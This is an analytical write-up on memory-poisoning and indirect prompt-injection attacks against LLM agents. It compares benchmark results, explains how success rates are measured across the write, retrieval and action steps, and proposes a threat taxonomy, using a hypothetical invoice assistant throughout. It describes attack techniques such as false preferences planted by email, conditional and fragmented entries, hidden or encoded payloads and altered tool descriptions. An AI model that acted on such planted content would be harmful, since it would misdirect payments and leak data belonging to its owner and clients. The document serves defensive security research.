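An attack through memory fails if the agent doesn't store the planted text, never retrieves it, or retrieves it and ignores it. Many published success rates cover only some of these steps, which can make an attack look far more reliable than it is.

### Testing the whole chain

For one attack and one later task, let W mean that the agent stored the planted content, R that the content came back into the context, and A that the agent then did what the attacker wanted. The probability that the attack succeeds on that task is

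P(A) = P(W) × P(R | W) × P(A | R)

where the vertical bar means "given". P(W) is write success, the product of the first two factors is retrieval success, and the product of all three is later-task success. Suppose that 60% of hostile emails leave a false preference in the invoice assistant's memory, that half of the later tasks then retrieve it, and that the assistant obeys it in 40% of those tasks. Later-task success is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. The assistant misdirects 12% of later invoices, although write success is five times as high.

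A reviewer can measure the whole chain on a test copy of the agent.

1. Put the payload where the attacker could put it, such as the body of an email, and give the assistant an ordinary task that makes it read that email. Record whether it does what the attacker wants straight away.
2. Compare the memory store before and after the session.
3. Open new sessions with requests the owner might really make, and log everything that memory returns.
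4. Look for the attacker's action in the tool calls as well as in the replies.
5. Repeat everything without the payload, so that mistakes the assistant would have made anyway don't count.

The test store should hold about as many genuine entries as the real one. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) scores writing, retrieval and use separately, and points out that genuine memories can crowd out a planted one during retrieval. Even after retrieval, the agent may reject the planted entry or follow stronger evidence in the current context. The test should also use the same memory system the company runs. Torres and colleagues criticise an earlier attack that worked only if the agent stored the same payload hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent.

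The 12% is a rate per task, so a reviewer who wants the chance of at least one misdirected invoice in a run has to count the affected runs directly. Treating ten invoices as independent would give 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72%, which is impossible because 40% of the emails never got into memory, so at most 60% of runs could be affected.

### One abbreviation, several rates

Papers on these attacks use the same few abbreviations to mean different things. ASR, short for "attack success rate", causes the most confusion.

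| Work | Abbreviation | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | ASR | Write success |
| Dash and colleagues | RSR | Successful writes that go on to influence the agent in a later session |
| Yang and colleagues | ISR | Write success, including partial copies |
| Yang and colleagues | ASR | Success in the session in which the agent first reads the payload |
| Yang and colleagues | RSR | Retrieval success |
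| Yang and colleagues | BRT | Later-task success |
| Patlan and colleagues | ASR | Success once the payload is already in the context |

Both versions of RSR stand for "retrieval success rate", but Dash and colleagues' version also requires the agent to act on what it retrieved. Their ASR measures only what the agent stored, and Yang and colleagues' ASR does not involve memory.

Two studies can define a success rate the same way but count successes more or less strictly. Yang and colleagues count a write as successful if the store keeps even a fragment of the payload's meaning, while Dash and colleagues require an entry that encodes the same directive as the attacker's target. This difference may explain some of the gap between the write rates in the two benchmarks, which are close to 100% in one and as low as 8% in the other.

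The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on which queries are counted. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the way agents form memories, computes ASR only over eligible queries, so ineligible queries cannot lower the rate. A high rate may also depend on an easy setting. MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues that needs only ordinary user access, had a reported injection success rate above 95%, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that it was tested "largely" under idealised or controlled conditions.

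### Tests that start after the write

CrAIBench, which Patlan and colleagues published in 2025, is the main source for the view that memory injection is stronger than prompt injection. It tests agents on cryptocurrency tasks, such as placing a limit order or voting on a proposal. The main experiment used 135 multi-step tasks and 564 injections. (The 2026 conference version has 166 tasks and 685 injections because it also includes single-step tasks.) Patlan and colleagues tested each attack under three system prompts: a plain one, one with security warnings, and one with an instruction to ask for confirmation before any transaction.

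The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these results are historical. The success rates below pool the detailed results over all tasks and prompts.

| Model | Prompt injection | Memory injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 34% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.4% | 55.1% |

Prompt injection almost never worked on the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while memory injection still succeeded more than half the time. The protective prompts don't explain the difference, because under the plain prompt the success rates were 1.8% for prompt injection and 75.4% for memory injection.

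However, the benchmark inserts the payload directly into the text that memory returns, so it sets P(W) and P(R | W) to 1 and measures only P(A | R). This is a fair assumption for ElizaOS if the attacker has already written to its recent history, because ElizaOS reloads that history every time. The invoice assistant stores and retrieves selectively. If it stored 60% of payloads and retrieved them in half of later tasks, a 55.1% chance of acting on a retrieved payload would mean that the attack succeeds in 16.5% of later tasks.

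The comparison between the two attacks is uneven in other ways. Both used the same core text, but Patlan and colleagues put the prompt injections inside a fixed wrapper that presented them as an important message from the user. They chose this wrapper because it had the highest success rate in earlier AgentDojo tests, and it also gave the attacker the user's and model's names. But the wrapper had been public since 2024, and developers may have trained newer models to resist it. The memory injections had only a neutral introduction saying that the text came from past tasks.

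The two payloads may also have reached the model with different authority. In a sample run that Patlan and colleagues print, the retrieved memory arrives in a message with the user role, whereas prompt injections arrive in tool results. Some deployed agents load memory this way, so the result is still relevant to them, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the text being a memory and how much from its place in the prompt.

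Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) also leave out the write step in the undefended runs of their benchmark, *MemPoison*, which is separate from the attack of the same name by Wang and colleagues. The benchmark has 1,227 cases in three levels, ranked by how hard the planted content is to catch when the agent saves it.

A first-level entry is false on its own, such as a wrong billing address for a client. Second-level entries look harmless individually and mislead the agent only in combination. For example, an attacker might record in separate entries that the client has two offices, that the second office handles bills faster, and what that office's address is. A third-level entry has no effect until a task meets its condition, such as a rule that applies only to invoices at the end of a quarter.

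| Level | Cases | Success without defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1: one false entry | 353 | 45.4% |
| 2: several entries that mislead together | 253 | 51.7% |
| 3: an entry that waits for a condition | 621 | 76.7% |

These are averages over ten models from 2024 and 2025. With no defence, the benchmark admits every record, and the agent sees the three that share the most words with its task. The store contains only the case's background and the planted entries, so few other records could displace the payload.

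The 76.7% comes only from tasks that meet the condition. If one invoice in twenty goes out at the end of a quarter, the same attack would succeed on about 3.8% of all invoices. That lower rate may suit an attacker who wants to avoid notice, but it makes the third level look less dominant than the table suggests.

The second-level figure may be too high for a different reason. Human reviewers often found that the separate entries failed to produce the intended effect together, and Gao and colleagues repaired or discarded those cases. The figure therefore describes well-made attacks, and an attacker's early attempts would probably succeed less often. The overall rate of 62.6% depends on the mix of cases, half of which are third-level. Weighting the levels equally would lower it to 57.9%.

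In CrAIBench, the more capable models resisted both attacks better. In Gao and colleagues' tests, however, attacks succeeded most often against GPT-5, at 66.9%, and least often against the older GPT-4o, at 54.7%. GPT-5 was also the most accurate model when its memory was clean. A model that is better at using its memory may also be more likely to act on a false address stored there, because it looks like any other address.

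### Write success and influence in two agents

MPBench, which Dash and colleagues published in June 2026, tests whether an attack gets its payload written to the agent's memory. Its 3,240 cases cover the six attack classes in their taxonomy. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025. In each case, the agent first carries out a task that exposes it to the payload. A judge model then inspects the memory store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase. Finally, the agent gets a question on a related subject in a new session, and the judge checks whether the agent's output reflects the planted entry.

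The second measurement covers retrieval and action together, counting only cases where the write succeeded. Multiplying it by the write success rate therefore gives the success rate of the whole chain.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: write | OpenClaw: influence given a write | OpenClaw: whole chain | HERMES: write | HERMES: influence given a write | HERMES: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
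| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Planted skill step | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
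| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

OpenClaw has no entry for planted skills because it doesn't turn finished tasks into procedures by itself.

The combined success rate depends on whether the rates are multiplied or averaged first. Dash and colleagues report averages over both agents of 50.5% for writes and 41.1% for influence, whose product is 20.7%. Multiplying the two rates within each class and then averaging gives 24.0%. The second figure is higher because HERMES is high on both measures, and multiplying the averages ignores that the two rates are high together.

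Measuring the full chain also changes which attacks look dangerous. Dash and colleagues observe that on HERMES, payloads without visible markers are nearly as effective as payloads with them. This is true of writes to memory, which succeed on average 65% of the time without markers and 68% with them. Over the full chain, the rates are 30% without markers and 56% with them, because HERMES is less likely to act on a false fact or precedent that it has stored. On OpenClaw, a conditional command gets into memory almost four times as often as an explicit one, but their success rates over the full chain are similar, at 9.4% for conditional commands and 8.1% for explicit ones.

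HERMES is about eight times as vulnerable as OpenClaw, although both use the same model. Part of the gap comes from how they write to memory, since HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to keep and a low threshold for compaction. The rest comes from how they load memory, since HERMES puts its saved memory into every session, while OpenClaw has to search for an entry first.

The difference in influence rates seems to matter more than the difference in write rates. OpenClaw's average chain success would be 10.3% if only its write rates were replaced with HERMES's, and 25.0% if only its influence rates were. These are rough estimates, since entries that one agent stores might not influence the other in the same way, but they suggest that a team with an agent like HERMES should look at automatic loading before it rewrites the retention policy.

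Neither average predicts what an attacker would achieve. An attacker who knows the agent will pick the most effective class of attack, which on HERMES succeeds 70.5% of the time. *MemForm* similarly warns that its own average combines attacks that need different kinds of access and is not "a unified risk estimate".

The measured rates are likely to be higher than the share of all later tasks affected, because the later question always concerns the subject of the planted entry, while many of a real user's requests would not. Another test condition could lower the rates. Cases that involve email, chat or web pages supply the outside text in a labelled block and tell the agent not to trust it. A real agent that fetches an email through a tool may get no such warning and might store more.

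### Five memory systems over many tasks

Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring what happens to a user over time. Their November 2026 benchmark, MemoryDojo, has 155 trajectories, each a sequence of 3 to 60 tasks that share one memory. The tasks come from AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and chat settings. Every task runs in a new session with a fresh context, so the payload can affect later tasks only through memory. The attacker adds one payload to one tool result, normally in the first task, and does nothing more. The attacker's goals include sending a particular email and transferring ten dollars.

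The benchmark supports five memory systems. A-MEM keeps a linked note for each session, Mem0 extracts facts, and Graphiti builds a graph of entities and their relations. Letta has a small core memory that the agent always sees, plus a larger archive. Memora links facts to the episodes they came from.

In 93 of the trajectories, all tasks belong to one setting. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna with unoptimised payloads.

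| Memory system | Retrieval success | Action given retrieval | Later-task success | Immediate success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 25.3% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 23.1% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 24.2% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 23.1% |

Immediate success is the share of runs in which the agent obeys the payload in the session where it first reads it.

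The chain calculation holds in every row. For A-MEM, 0.8984 × 0.2339 = 0.2101, which matches the reported 21.02% except for rounding. The product omits write success because the retrieval figure already includes it. Yang and colleagues calculate retrieval over all later tasks, including those in runs where the write failed. Mem0 stored the payload in 60.8% of runs, and multiplying by that figure as well would give 4.8% instead of 7.9%. The write rate is a necessary factor for MPBench but not for MemoryDojo, although both papers call the rate that follows it RSR.

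Write success was about 98% or more in the other four systems, so most of the differences between them come from retrieval. Graphiti stores the text of a session but returns only the relations it has extracted. In a banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored text contained the whole payload, but the returned relations omitted it. In Memora, by contrast, a harmless fact that matches the request may bring back the linked episode, including the payload.

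Agents don't always act on the planted content they retrieve, either. With another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and payloads that a search program had improved, Letta returned planted content on every later task, but the agent obeyed it on only 15.1% of them. GPT-5.4-mini with Graphiti retrieved planted content on 38.1% of tasks and obeyed it on 0.3%. A test that measured only retrieval would have greatly overstated the danger of both combinations.

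The Letta results also show why affected runs should be counted separately. The attack succeeded on 15.3% of Letta's later tasks and at least once in 16.7% of its runs, so the successes must have been concentrated in a few runs where the agent obeyed repeatedly. With A-MEM, the attack succeeded on 21.0% of later tasks but at least once in 45.7% of runs. At similar per-task rates, one company could therefore have a few badly affected users while another has many users who each see an occasional wrong action.

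### Immediate and later effects of one payload

With plain payloads, immediate success was higher than later-task success in all five systems. Yang and colleagues then had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improve the payloads for each memory system. The model received a description of the system and reports on where earlier attempts had failed, and it tested its revisions on a separate set of simulated tasks.

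| Memory system | Immediate success, optimised payload | Later-task success, optimised payload |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 29.8% |

The order has reversed in every system. Most of the gain came from the last step, in which the agent acts on what it retrieved. For Letta, retrieval success rose only from 64.9% to 72.2%, while the chance of action after retrieval rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. Mem0 differed in that its write success also improved, from 60.8% to 77.4%.

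The search selected payloads for their effect on later tasks, not for immediate success, so it is not surprising that later-task success overtook immediate success. A search for immediate success might have produced the opposite result, but the experiment doesn't include one.

The reversal also depends on the model. The search targeted GPT-5.6 Luna. When Yang and colleagues tried the same payloads on other models from 2026, success on later tasks exceeded immediate success in three of the five systems with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and in two with GLM-5.3-Flash. With GPT-5.4-mini, immediate success stayed higher in all five. In Mem0, for example, GPT-5.4-mini obeyed the payload immediately in 64.5% of runs but on only 2.0% of later tasks. An operator who changes an agent's model therefore needs to repeat both measurements.

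Most agents will have some history before an attack, so testing them with an empty memory is unrealistic. Yang and colleagues ran 31 longer trajectories that mix all four settings, once with an empty memory and once after loading about 50 earlier benign conversations, or roughly 500 messages.

| Memory system | Retrieval success: empty memory | Retrieval success: long history | Later-task success: empty memory | Later-task success: long history |
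|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

Even with an empty memory, the rates are much lower than in the single-setting trajectories. A payload about bank transfers has less influence when the next task is to find a hotel. In A-MEM, later-task success was 22.3% on tasks in the payload's own setting and 3.5% on tasks in other settings. The invoice assistant does one kind of work, so the single-setting figures probably fit it better, at least in its first weeks.

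The history reduced the attack's later-task success by 37% to 60% in four systems and eliminated it in Letta. Write success hardly changed, so the genuine entries seem to protect the user mainly by competing with the planted one for retrieval. Yang and colleagues suggest that in Letta the existing memories also influence what enters core memory. The protection was incomplete, since the attack still affected 45.2% of Memora's runs at least once.

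Letta's zero attack success rate comes from 124 runs. By a standard rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is 2.4%. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs reuse the same 31 trajectories with four different goals and so are not fully independent. This result does not prove that an agent with a long history is safe.

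### Whether memory injection is the more powerful attack

In CrAIBench's tests of models from 2024 and early 2025, text presented as a retrieved memory was more likely to make the agent misbehave than similar text in a tool result with a well-known wrapper. This finding is narrower than Patlan and colleagues' conclusion that memory injection attacks are "significantly more powerful than prompt injections". An attacker who can already write to an agent's memory, and whose entries are always retrieved, should expect the higher rates.

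MemoryDojo is better evidence about attacks by an outsider who can only send an email, because it follows the same payload from the first reading to its later effects. With plain payloads, the memory route succeeded less often on a given task than the immediate one. It also succeeded less often in all five systems when they had a long history, where immediate success ranged from 3.2% to 20.2%. It succeeded more often in all five only when the payloads were built for the purpose, the systems used one particular model and the memory started empty. MPBench doesn't help settle the question because it has no matching test of immediate success.

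But a stored payload gets many chances, while an ordinary prompt injection usually gets one each time the agent reads it. Let p be immediate success, q later-task success and n the number of later tasks. One payload then causes p harmful actions at once, on average, and nq through memory. The memory route does more damage when

n > p / q

For plain payloads in MemoryDojo, the immediate success rate divided by the success rate per later task (p / q) is between 1.1 and 3.0, so the harm done through memory exceeds the immediate harm by about the third later task. The single-setting trajectories have 7.6 later tasks on average, over which a payload in A-MEM caused about 1.6 harmful actions through memory, compared with 0.25 immediately. With a long history, the break-even point is between two and five later tasks, except for Letta, where the harm done through memory never matches the immediate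 harm.

This calculation treats q as constant and assumes that nobody intervenes. In the longer trajectories, later-task success fell in every system except Letta as more tasks separated the agent from the payload. A real owner might also notice the first misdirected invoice and remove the false entry, which the benchmark doesn't simulate. An attacker who can email the company once can usually email it again, so a weekly prompt injection might do as much damage as a single stored one, though with more chances of being noticed.

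Memory injection is therefore usually the more damaging attack on an agent that does similar work many times, even where each attempt is less likely to succeed. At ten invoices a week, the invoice assistant would pass the break-even point in a few days on most of these figures. Memory injection is a smaller risk for an agent that performs one transfer a month, and its operator should worry first about what the agent does on the day it reads the hostile text.

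## Choosing what a unified threat taxonomy records

A success rate is of little use without a record of the attack it measures, and researchers don't yet record attacks in a common form. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injections, counts more than twenty public datasets with incompatible vocabularies. Some datasets classify attacks by how the payload arrives, others by the attacker's goal or by how the text was generated.

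A team needs a way to decide which properties of an attack get their own field, because most of the details it knows would never affect a decision.

### A test for each field

In their November 2026 taxonomy of indirect prompt injection, Chang and colleagues include a property only if it draws a distinction that no other field can fully express. Changing the property's value must also affect whether an existing defence works, what that defence has to observe, where it has to intervene or what it has to assume about the system.

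Suppose an email asks the invoice assistant to forward one invoice to an outsider. Information-flow control can stop the email from causing that transfer by labelling data by source and enforcing, outside the model, what data with each label may influence. If the email instead asks the assistant to save a standing rule about forwarding invoices, the assistant may retrieve that rule next week and treat it as trusted guidance, so the operator also needs to control what the assistant saves. Because these attacks need different defences, the taxonomy should record whether an attack writes to the assistant's memory. It does not need to record the sender's motive, because the same controls stop a greedy fraudster and a resentful former client.

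The test can exclude information that is useful for other purposes. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a documentation file as when it was in a code or data file. This helps a reviewer decide which files to prioritise, even if one defence would protect them all.

### Nine dimensions of an injected instruction

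Chang and colleagues end up with nine dimensions, each with two values.

| Dimension | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted | The same instruction comes from a stranger, or from a colleague whose emails the system trusts |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several | One email contains the whole attack, or an email and its attachment each contain half |
| Presentation visibility | Visible or hidden | The text is in the body of a web page, or in a comment that the browser doesn't display |
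| Instruction interpretability | Readable or in need of decoding | The text is in plain English, or in an encoding such as Base64 |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | The assistant should forward an invoice, or should do so only if the owner asks to pay it |
| Agent state modification | None or lasting | The assistant should copy one invoice to the attacker, or save a rule to copy all of them |
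| Topic relation | Off-topic or on-topic | An advertisement replaces the invoice summary, or the summary gives a false total |
| Intended effect | Changed actions or changed content only | The assistant pays an invoice it should only summarise, or summarises it with a false total |
| Original-task completion | Disrupted or preserved | A report goes only to the attacker, or to both the attacker and the user's supervisor |

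The source label follows the system's policy and doesn't guarantee that the sender is honest. Visibility depends on which view a person inspects, and interpretability depends on that person's languages and technical background. State modification, effect and task completion describe what the attacker intended, so their labels stay the same even if the agent ignores the payload. A tester should separately record what the agent did.

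The dimensions are distinct but not independent. An attacker can keep a payload on-topic by making it wait for a request about the right subject. An assistant can save a rule from an untrusted email and later read it back as trusted text. Effect and task completion together determine how easy an attack is to notice. If the assistant completes the task and the only effect is that some of the content is wrong, checking its actions and whether it finished won't reveal the problem.

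### Why the task and the system belong in the record

Earlier taxonomies mostly classified the planted text by itself. Chang and colleagues classify it together with the task the user authorised and the relevant facts about the system, such as its trust policy, tools and stored state. A reviewer who sees only the planted text can determine its fragmentation, interpretability and conditionality, but not the other properties in the taxonomy.

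The effect of an injected instruction can depend on what the owner asked the assistant to do. For example, an invoice might contain an injected instruction to pay a certain account. If the owner asked for a summary, the attack changes the agent's actions by adding a payment that nobody requested. If the owner asked the assistant to pay the invoice, the payment was due anyway and the attack changes only the account number. A check for unexpected tool calls could catch the unrequested payment but would miss the changed account.

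Facts about the system can also rule values out. An attack cannot make a lasting change to the memory of an assistant that has none, and it cannot hide an instruction in a plain-text display with no hidden fields. The reviewer can establish such facts from documented or observable properties, without knowing how the model works internally.

The drawback is that a record applies to only one deployment. If the operator adds a payment tool or turns on memory, someone has to classify the same email again. The extra work is reasonable, since the email may need a different defence after the change.

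### Combinations that benchmarks leave untested

Chang and colleagues used the nine dimensions to compare nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo. Most attacks in these benchmarks were visible, readable, unconditional and contained in a single payload, and did not try to change the agent's stored state. The less common values came mainly from benchmarks built to study them.

The size of a dataset did not reliably indicate how varied its attacks were. LLMail-Inject, collected from a public competition, has 208,095 unique attacks on an email assistant, but only four scenarios, which fix the attacker's goal and the intended effect.

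Nine dimensions form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, for 144 combinations in all. The nine benchmarks together left 19 of them (13.2%) untested. Fifteen of those 19 were among the 36 combinations that join two of the less common values, such as a hidden payload that also changes stored state. The benchmarks therefore left 42% of that group untested, compared with under 4% of the other 108 combinations.

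The 13% figure is a generous estimate of coverage because a combination counts as tested if a single benchmark contains it, however few the cases. The figure also covers only pairs of properties, not combinations of three or more, and the nine dimensions allow 512 complete descriptions.

To see whether such gaps matter, Chang and colleagues took 40 AgentDojo cases and had a model rewrite each one to be conditional, on-topic and limited to content. Against GPT-5.6 Luna with no added defence, none of the original attacks succeeded, but 17.5% of the rewritten ones did. Rewriting raised the success rate from 0% to 45% against GPT-4o mini and from 5% to 25% against Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024.

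These increases don't isolate the effect of the three properties. The researchers chose Luna partly because it had resisted all the original attacks, so its rate could only rise. The rewriting could also change the user's task and the attacker's goal, and getting an agent to add a false sentence to a reply is easier than getting it to email out every file. Still, the experiment shows that a perfect score on 40 familiar attacks doesn't rule out weaknesses to modestly changed ones.

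### What each scheme cannot tell apart

Patlan and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the context that the attacker alters. Suppose one email instructs the invoice assistant to use a new billing address, and another contains a forged record of a client message giving the same address. Both alter external data, so both are indirect prompt injection. But Choi and colleagues found that a filter that looks for commands has some chance of catching the instruction and almost none of catching the forged record.

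The nine dimensions don't distinguish those two emails either. Both come from an untrusted source, are visible and readable, concern the user's task and change only an address. A reviewer would give them the same nine labels, or leave out the forged record because it contains no instruction.

Dash and colleagues link each attack on memory to a write channel and the vulnerabilities it exploits. In their table, false facts and false precedents share the same channel and the same three vulnerabilities, and so do explicit and conditional commands. Their six attack classes separate these cases but still group a false preference that affects every invoice with one that affects only invoices at the end of a quarter, because both are false facts that suit the agent's retention policy. The conditional class doesn't separate these two, because its condition governs when the agent saves the entry, not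 when it acts on it.

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, published a broader taxonomy in September, based on 66 studies. They describe a threat as

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

where S is the surface affected, such as memory or tools, B is the boundary the attack crosses, P is the security property it violates, and A is the type of agent architecture on which researchers have tested it. Each can have several values. The scheme separates the place where an attack enters from the place where it does harm, which a single list of attack types tends to confuse. For example, a hostile tool result and a forged message from another agent can both corrupt an agent's reasoning, but they cross different boundaries.

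Baek and colleagues group threats into 32 families and put direct and indirect prompt injection in the same family, though the boundary can still separate individual attacks within it. A more serious limit, which they acknowledge, is that the labels don't record the order of events.

In one attack on the invoice assistant, a forged bill might lead it to make a false payment on Monday and then save the payee to memory. In another, an email might plant the payee in memory on Monday and lead the assistant to pay it on Thursday. Both attacks affect memory, reasoning and tools, enter through a tool, and violate the integrity of stored knowledge and actions. Deleting the memory entry on Tuesday would prevent Thursday's payment but would be too late to prevent Monday's.

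The architecture label would also fail Chang and colleagues' test. The label records where researchers have tried an attack, which helps readers find gaps in the evidence but not identify which defence would stop the attack.

*PIAtlas* sorts attacks into six classes by how the attacker constructed the instruction to subvert the model. A reviewer using only these classes would classify an instruction the same way in a one-off email and in a stored memory, even though deleting the email doesn't remove the memory.

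*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. It assigns each of 284 published attacks one main class, based on the attack's decisive mechanism, and records access, insertion point, activation, objective and persistence separately. The single class makes attacks easy to count, while the separate fields keep details that the class would hide. The activation field adds nothing for backdoor attacks, since all 19 activate on a trigger, partly because the class covers only attacks with triggers.

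### A combined scheme

The following set of fields combines what each scheme has that the others lack, and none of these works proposes it. It covers direct injection and memory injection as well as the indirect prompt injection that Chang and colleagues considered. Nobody has yet tested how consistently reviewers can apply it.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Whether the attacker is an outsider, a trusted sender, a user, a supplier or someone who can write to storage |
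| Context part altered | System prompt, user's prompt, tool description, tool result, retrieved document, memory, plan, summary or message from another agent |
| What the payload passes for | An instruction, trusted data, a precedent or an outsider's claim |
| Route into storage and duration | The write channel, if there is one, and how long the payload can keep having an effect |
| Trigger | Any condition for saving the payload, and any condition for acting on it |
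| Fragmentation | One payload, or several that work together |
| Relation to the user's task | Whether the attack changes the result the user asked for or pursues something else |
| Effect | A changed set of actions or only changed content, and whether the user's task still gets done |
| Who is affected | The owner, another user, the operator or somebody outside |

Each field has to pass the test, which means finding two attacks that differ in that field and need different defences.

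The **access** field records what access the attacker has, expanding Chang and colleagues' source label. An outsider and a dishonest colleague can send the assistant the same email, but restrictions on untrusted sources hold back only the outsider. Stopping a former employee who still has a working database password requires a different remedy from either.

**Context part.** The supplier of an outside tool can put the same hidden instruction in the tool's description or in its results. An operator who requires approval for every changed description blocks the first route but not the second, because results change with every call.

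**What the payload passes for.** This field has the strongest evidence of any in the scheme, because Choi and colleagues found that most defences that stopped instruction injections let many data injections through. False precedents may need a separate value from stated preferences, since the assistant's program could check a precedent against the log of tool calls, whereas only the owner can confirm a preference. That argument is plausible, but Dash and colleagues' experiments didn't test such a check. The value "outsider's claim" covers cases such as fake posts that praise a token, where the agent correctly identifies the posts as written by strangers but relies on them anyway. Better source labels would not help in those cases, but independent evidence might.

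A false preference can enter memory because it fits the retention policy or because a summary includes it, and a stricter retention policy addresses only the first route. Duration doesn't qualify as a separate field, because it mostly follows from the route and the part of the context affected. It is still useful to record duration alongside the route, since a changed tool description reaches the model in every session without ever entering memory.

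**Trigger.** You can't tell when a payload will act from where it is stored. Among the malicious skill package attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues coded, 22 took effect when code ran and 11 on installation, loading or update. The trigger also affects defences. Gao and colleagues, using models from 2024 and 2025, tested a check that compares each new memory with what the agent already knows. The check cut the success rate of single false entries by 89%, to 4.8%, but cut the rate for entries that wait for a condition by only 64%, to 27.8%. The two groups of entries also differed in content, so the trigger may not explain the whole gap.

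**Fragmentation.** Gao and colleagues also tried ranking retrieved memories by the reliability of their source. This lowered the success rate of single false entries by less than two percentage points, but cut the rate for attacks spread over several entries by about two thirds, to 17.0%. Fragmented attacks were probably affected more because they need all their pieces in the context together, so losing one piece can break the attack.

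The reviewer should record how a payload relates to the agent's task, because a defence that rejects irrelevant steps can't be expected to stop relevant ones, as the tests of plan injection showed. A stored payload may relate differently to the task in which the agent reads it and the task in which it takes effect, so the reviewer should record both relations.

**Effect.** This field records whether the attack adds an action or alters an expected one, and whether the user's task still gets done. The first distinction meets the test because a list of permitted tools can block an unrequested payment but not an expected payment to the wrong account. The second meets it because the owner may notice a missing invoice but not an extra copy of one. Combining the two in one field keeps the form shorter.

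A taxonomy should record who is affected by an attack, because the right defense can depend on it. Melissa planted a memory that misdirected Bob's ether, and a customer might trick a car dealer's chatbot into giving a discount. Both attackers are users, but keeping a separate memory for each user would have protected Bob and not the dealer.

This list omits two of the nine dimensions, hiding the payload and encoding it, although both pass the test. Either can defeat a human reviewer or a filter, but Chang and colleagues point out that testers can easily encode an existing payload without changing its goal. Attackers can do the same, so a threat model should assume that any payload might be hidden or encoded. Benchmark builders should keep both dimensions, and an incident report can mention them in a note on technique.

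Chang and colleagues expect other additions as agents change. They suggest recording the payload's medium for agents that read images or listen to audio, and how the payload spreads for multi-agent systems. Each addition would have to pass the same test.

### The invoice assistant's records

The table describes four possible attacks on the assistant. In the last one, the supplier of a tool for checking bank details adds a hidden instruction to collect unpaid invoices, as in Microsoft's scenario.

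| Field | Instruction to copy invoices | Forged email from a client | False preference | Changed tool description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Outsider who can email the company | Outsider who can email the company | Outsider who can email the company | Supplier of an approved tool |
| Context part altered | Tool result: email body | Tool result: email body | Email body on Monday, memory on Thursday | Tool description |
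| What the payload passes for | Instruction | Trusted data | Outsider's claim on Monday, trusted data on Thursday | Instruction |
| Route into storage and duration | None; until the session ends | None; until the session ends | Retention policy; until someone deletes every copy | None; every session until someone removes it |
| Trigger | None | None | None | None |
| Fragmentation | One payload | One payload | One payload | One payload |
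| Relation to the user's task | On-topic | On-topic | On-topic | Off-topic |
| Effect | Extra email; task done | Changed address; task not done | Changed address; task not done | Extra search and disclosure; task done |
| Who is affected | Owner and client | Owner and client | Owner and client | Owner and clients |

The instruction and the forged email have the same values in seven of the nine fields. They differ in what the payload appears to be and in its effect, and those differences are enough to defeat a filter for commands or a check for unexpected actions. A reviewer who recorded only the route of entry would see the two as a single risk.

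The false preference needs two values in two fields because it moves from the email to memory and loses its source on the way.

The trigger and fragmentation rows each have the same value throughout, which suggests attacks the team has not yet considered. A fraudster could make the false preference apply only to invoices above a certain amount, or spread it over three emails that each look harmless. A tester can create such variants by changing one field at a time, much as Chang and colleagues did with the AgentDojo cases. Some changes will affect other fields too, so the tester should fill in the whole record again.

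### Whether nine fields are too many

A long form is useful only if different people fill it in the same way. Truong-Le and colleagues had two coders classify attacks independently before resolving their differences. The coders chose the same main class for 78.6% of the 159 attacks they could compare, which is 0.75 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed only 40.9% of the time on which part of the system a safeguard acts on.

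Each additional field also makes it less likely that two reviewers will fill in every field identically. If they agreed on each field 78.6% of the time, independently, they would agree on all nine in only about 11% of cases (0.786⁹ ≈ 0.11). With five fields, the figure would be 30%.

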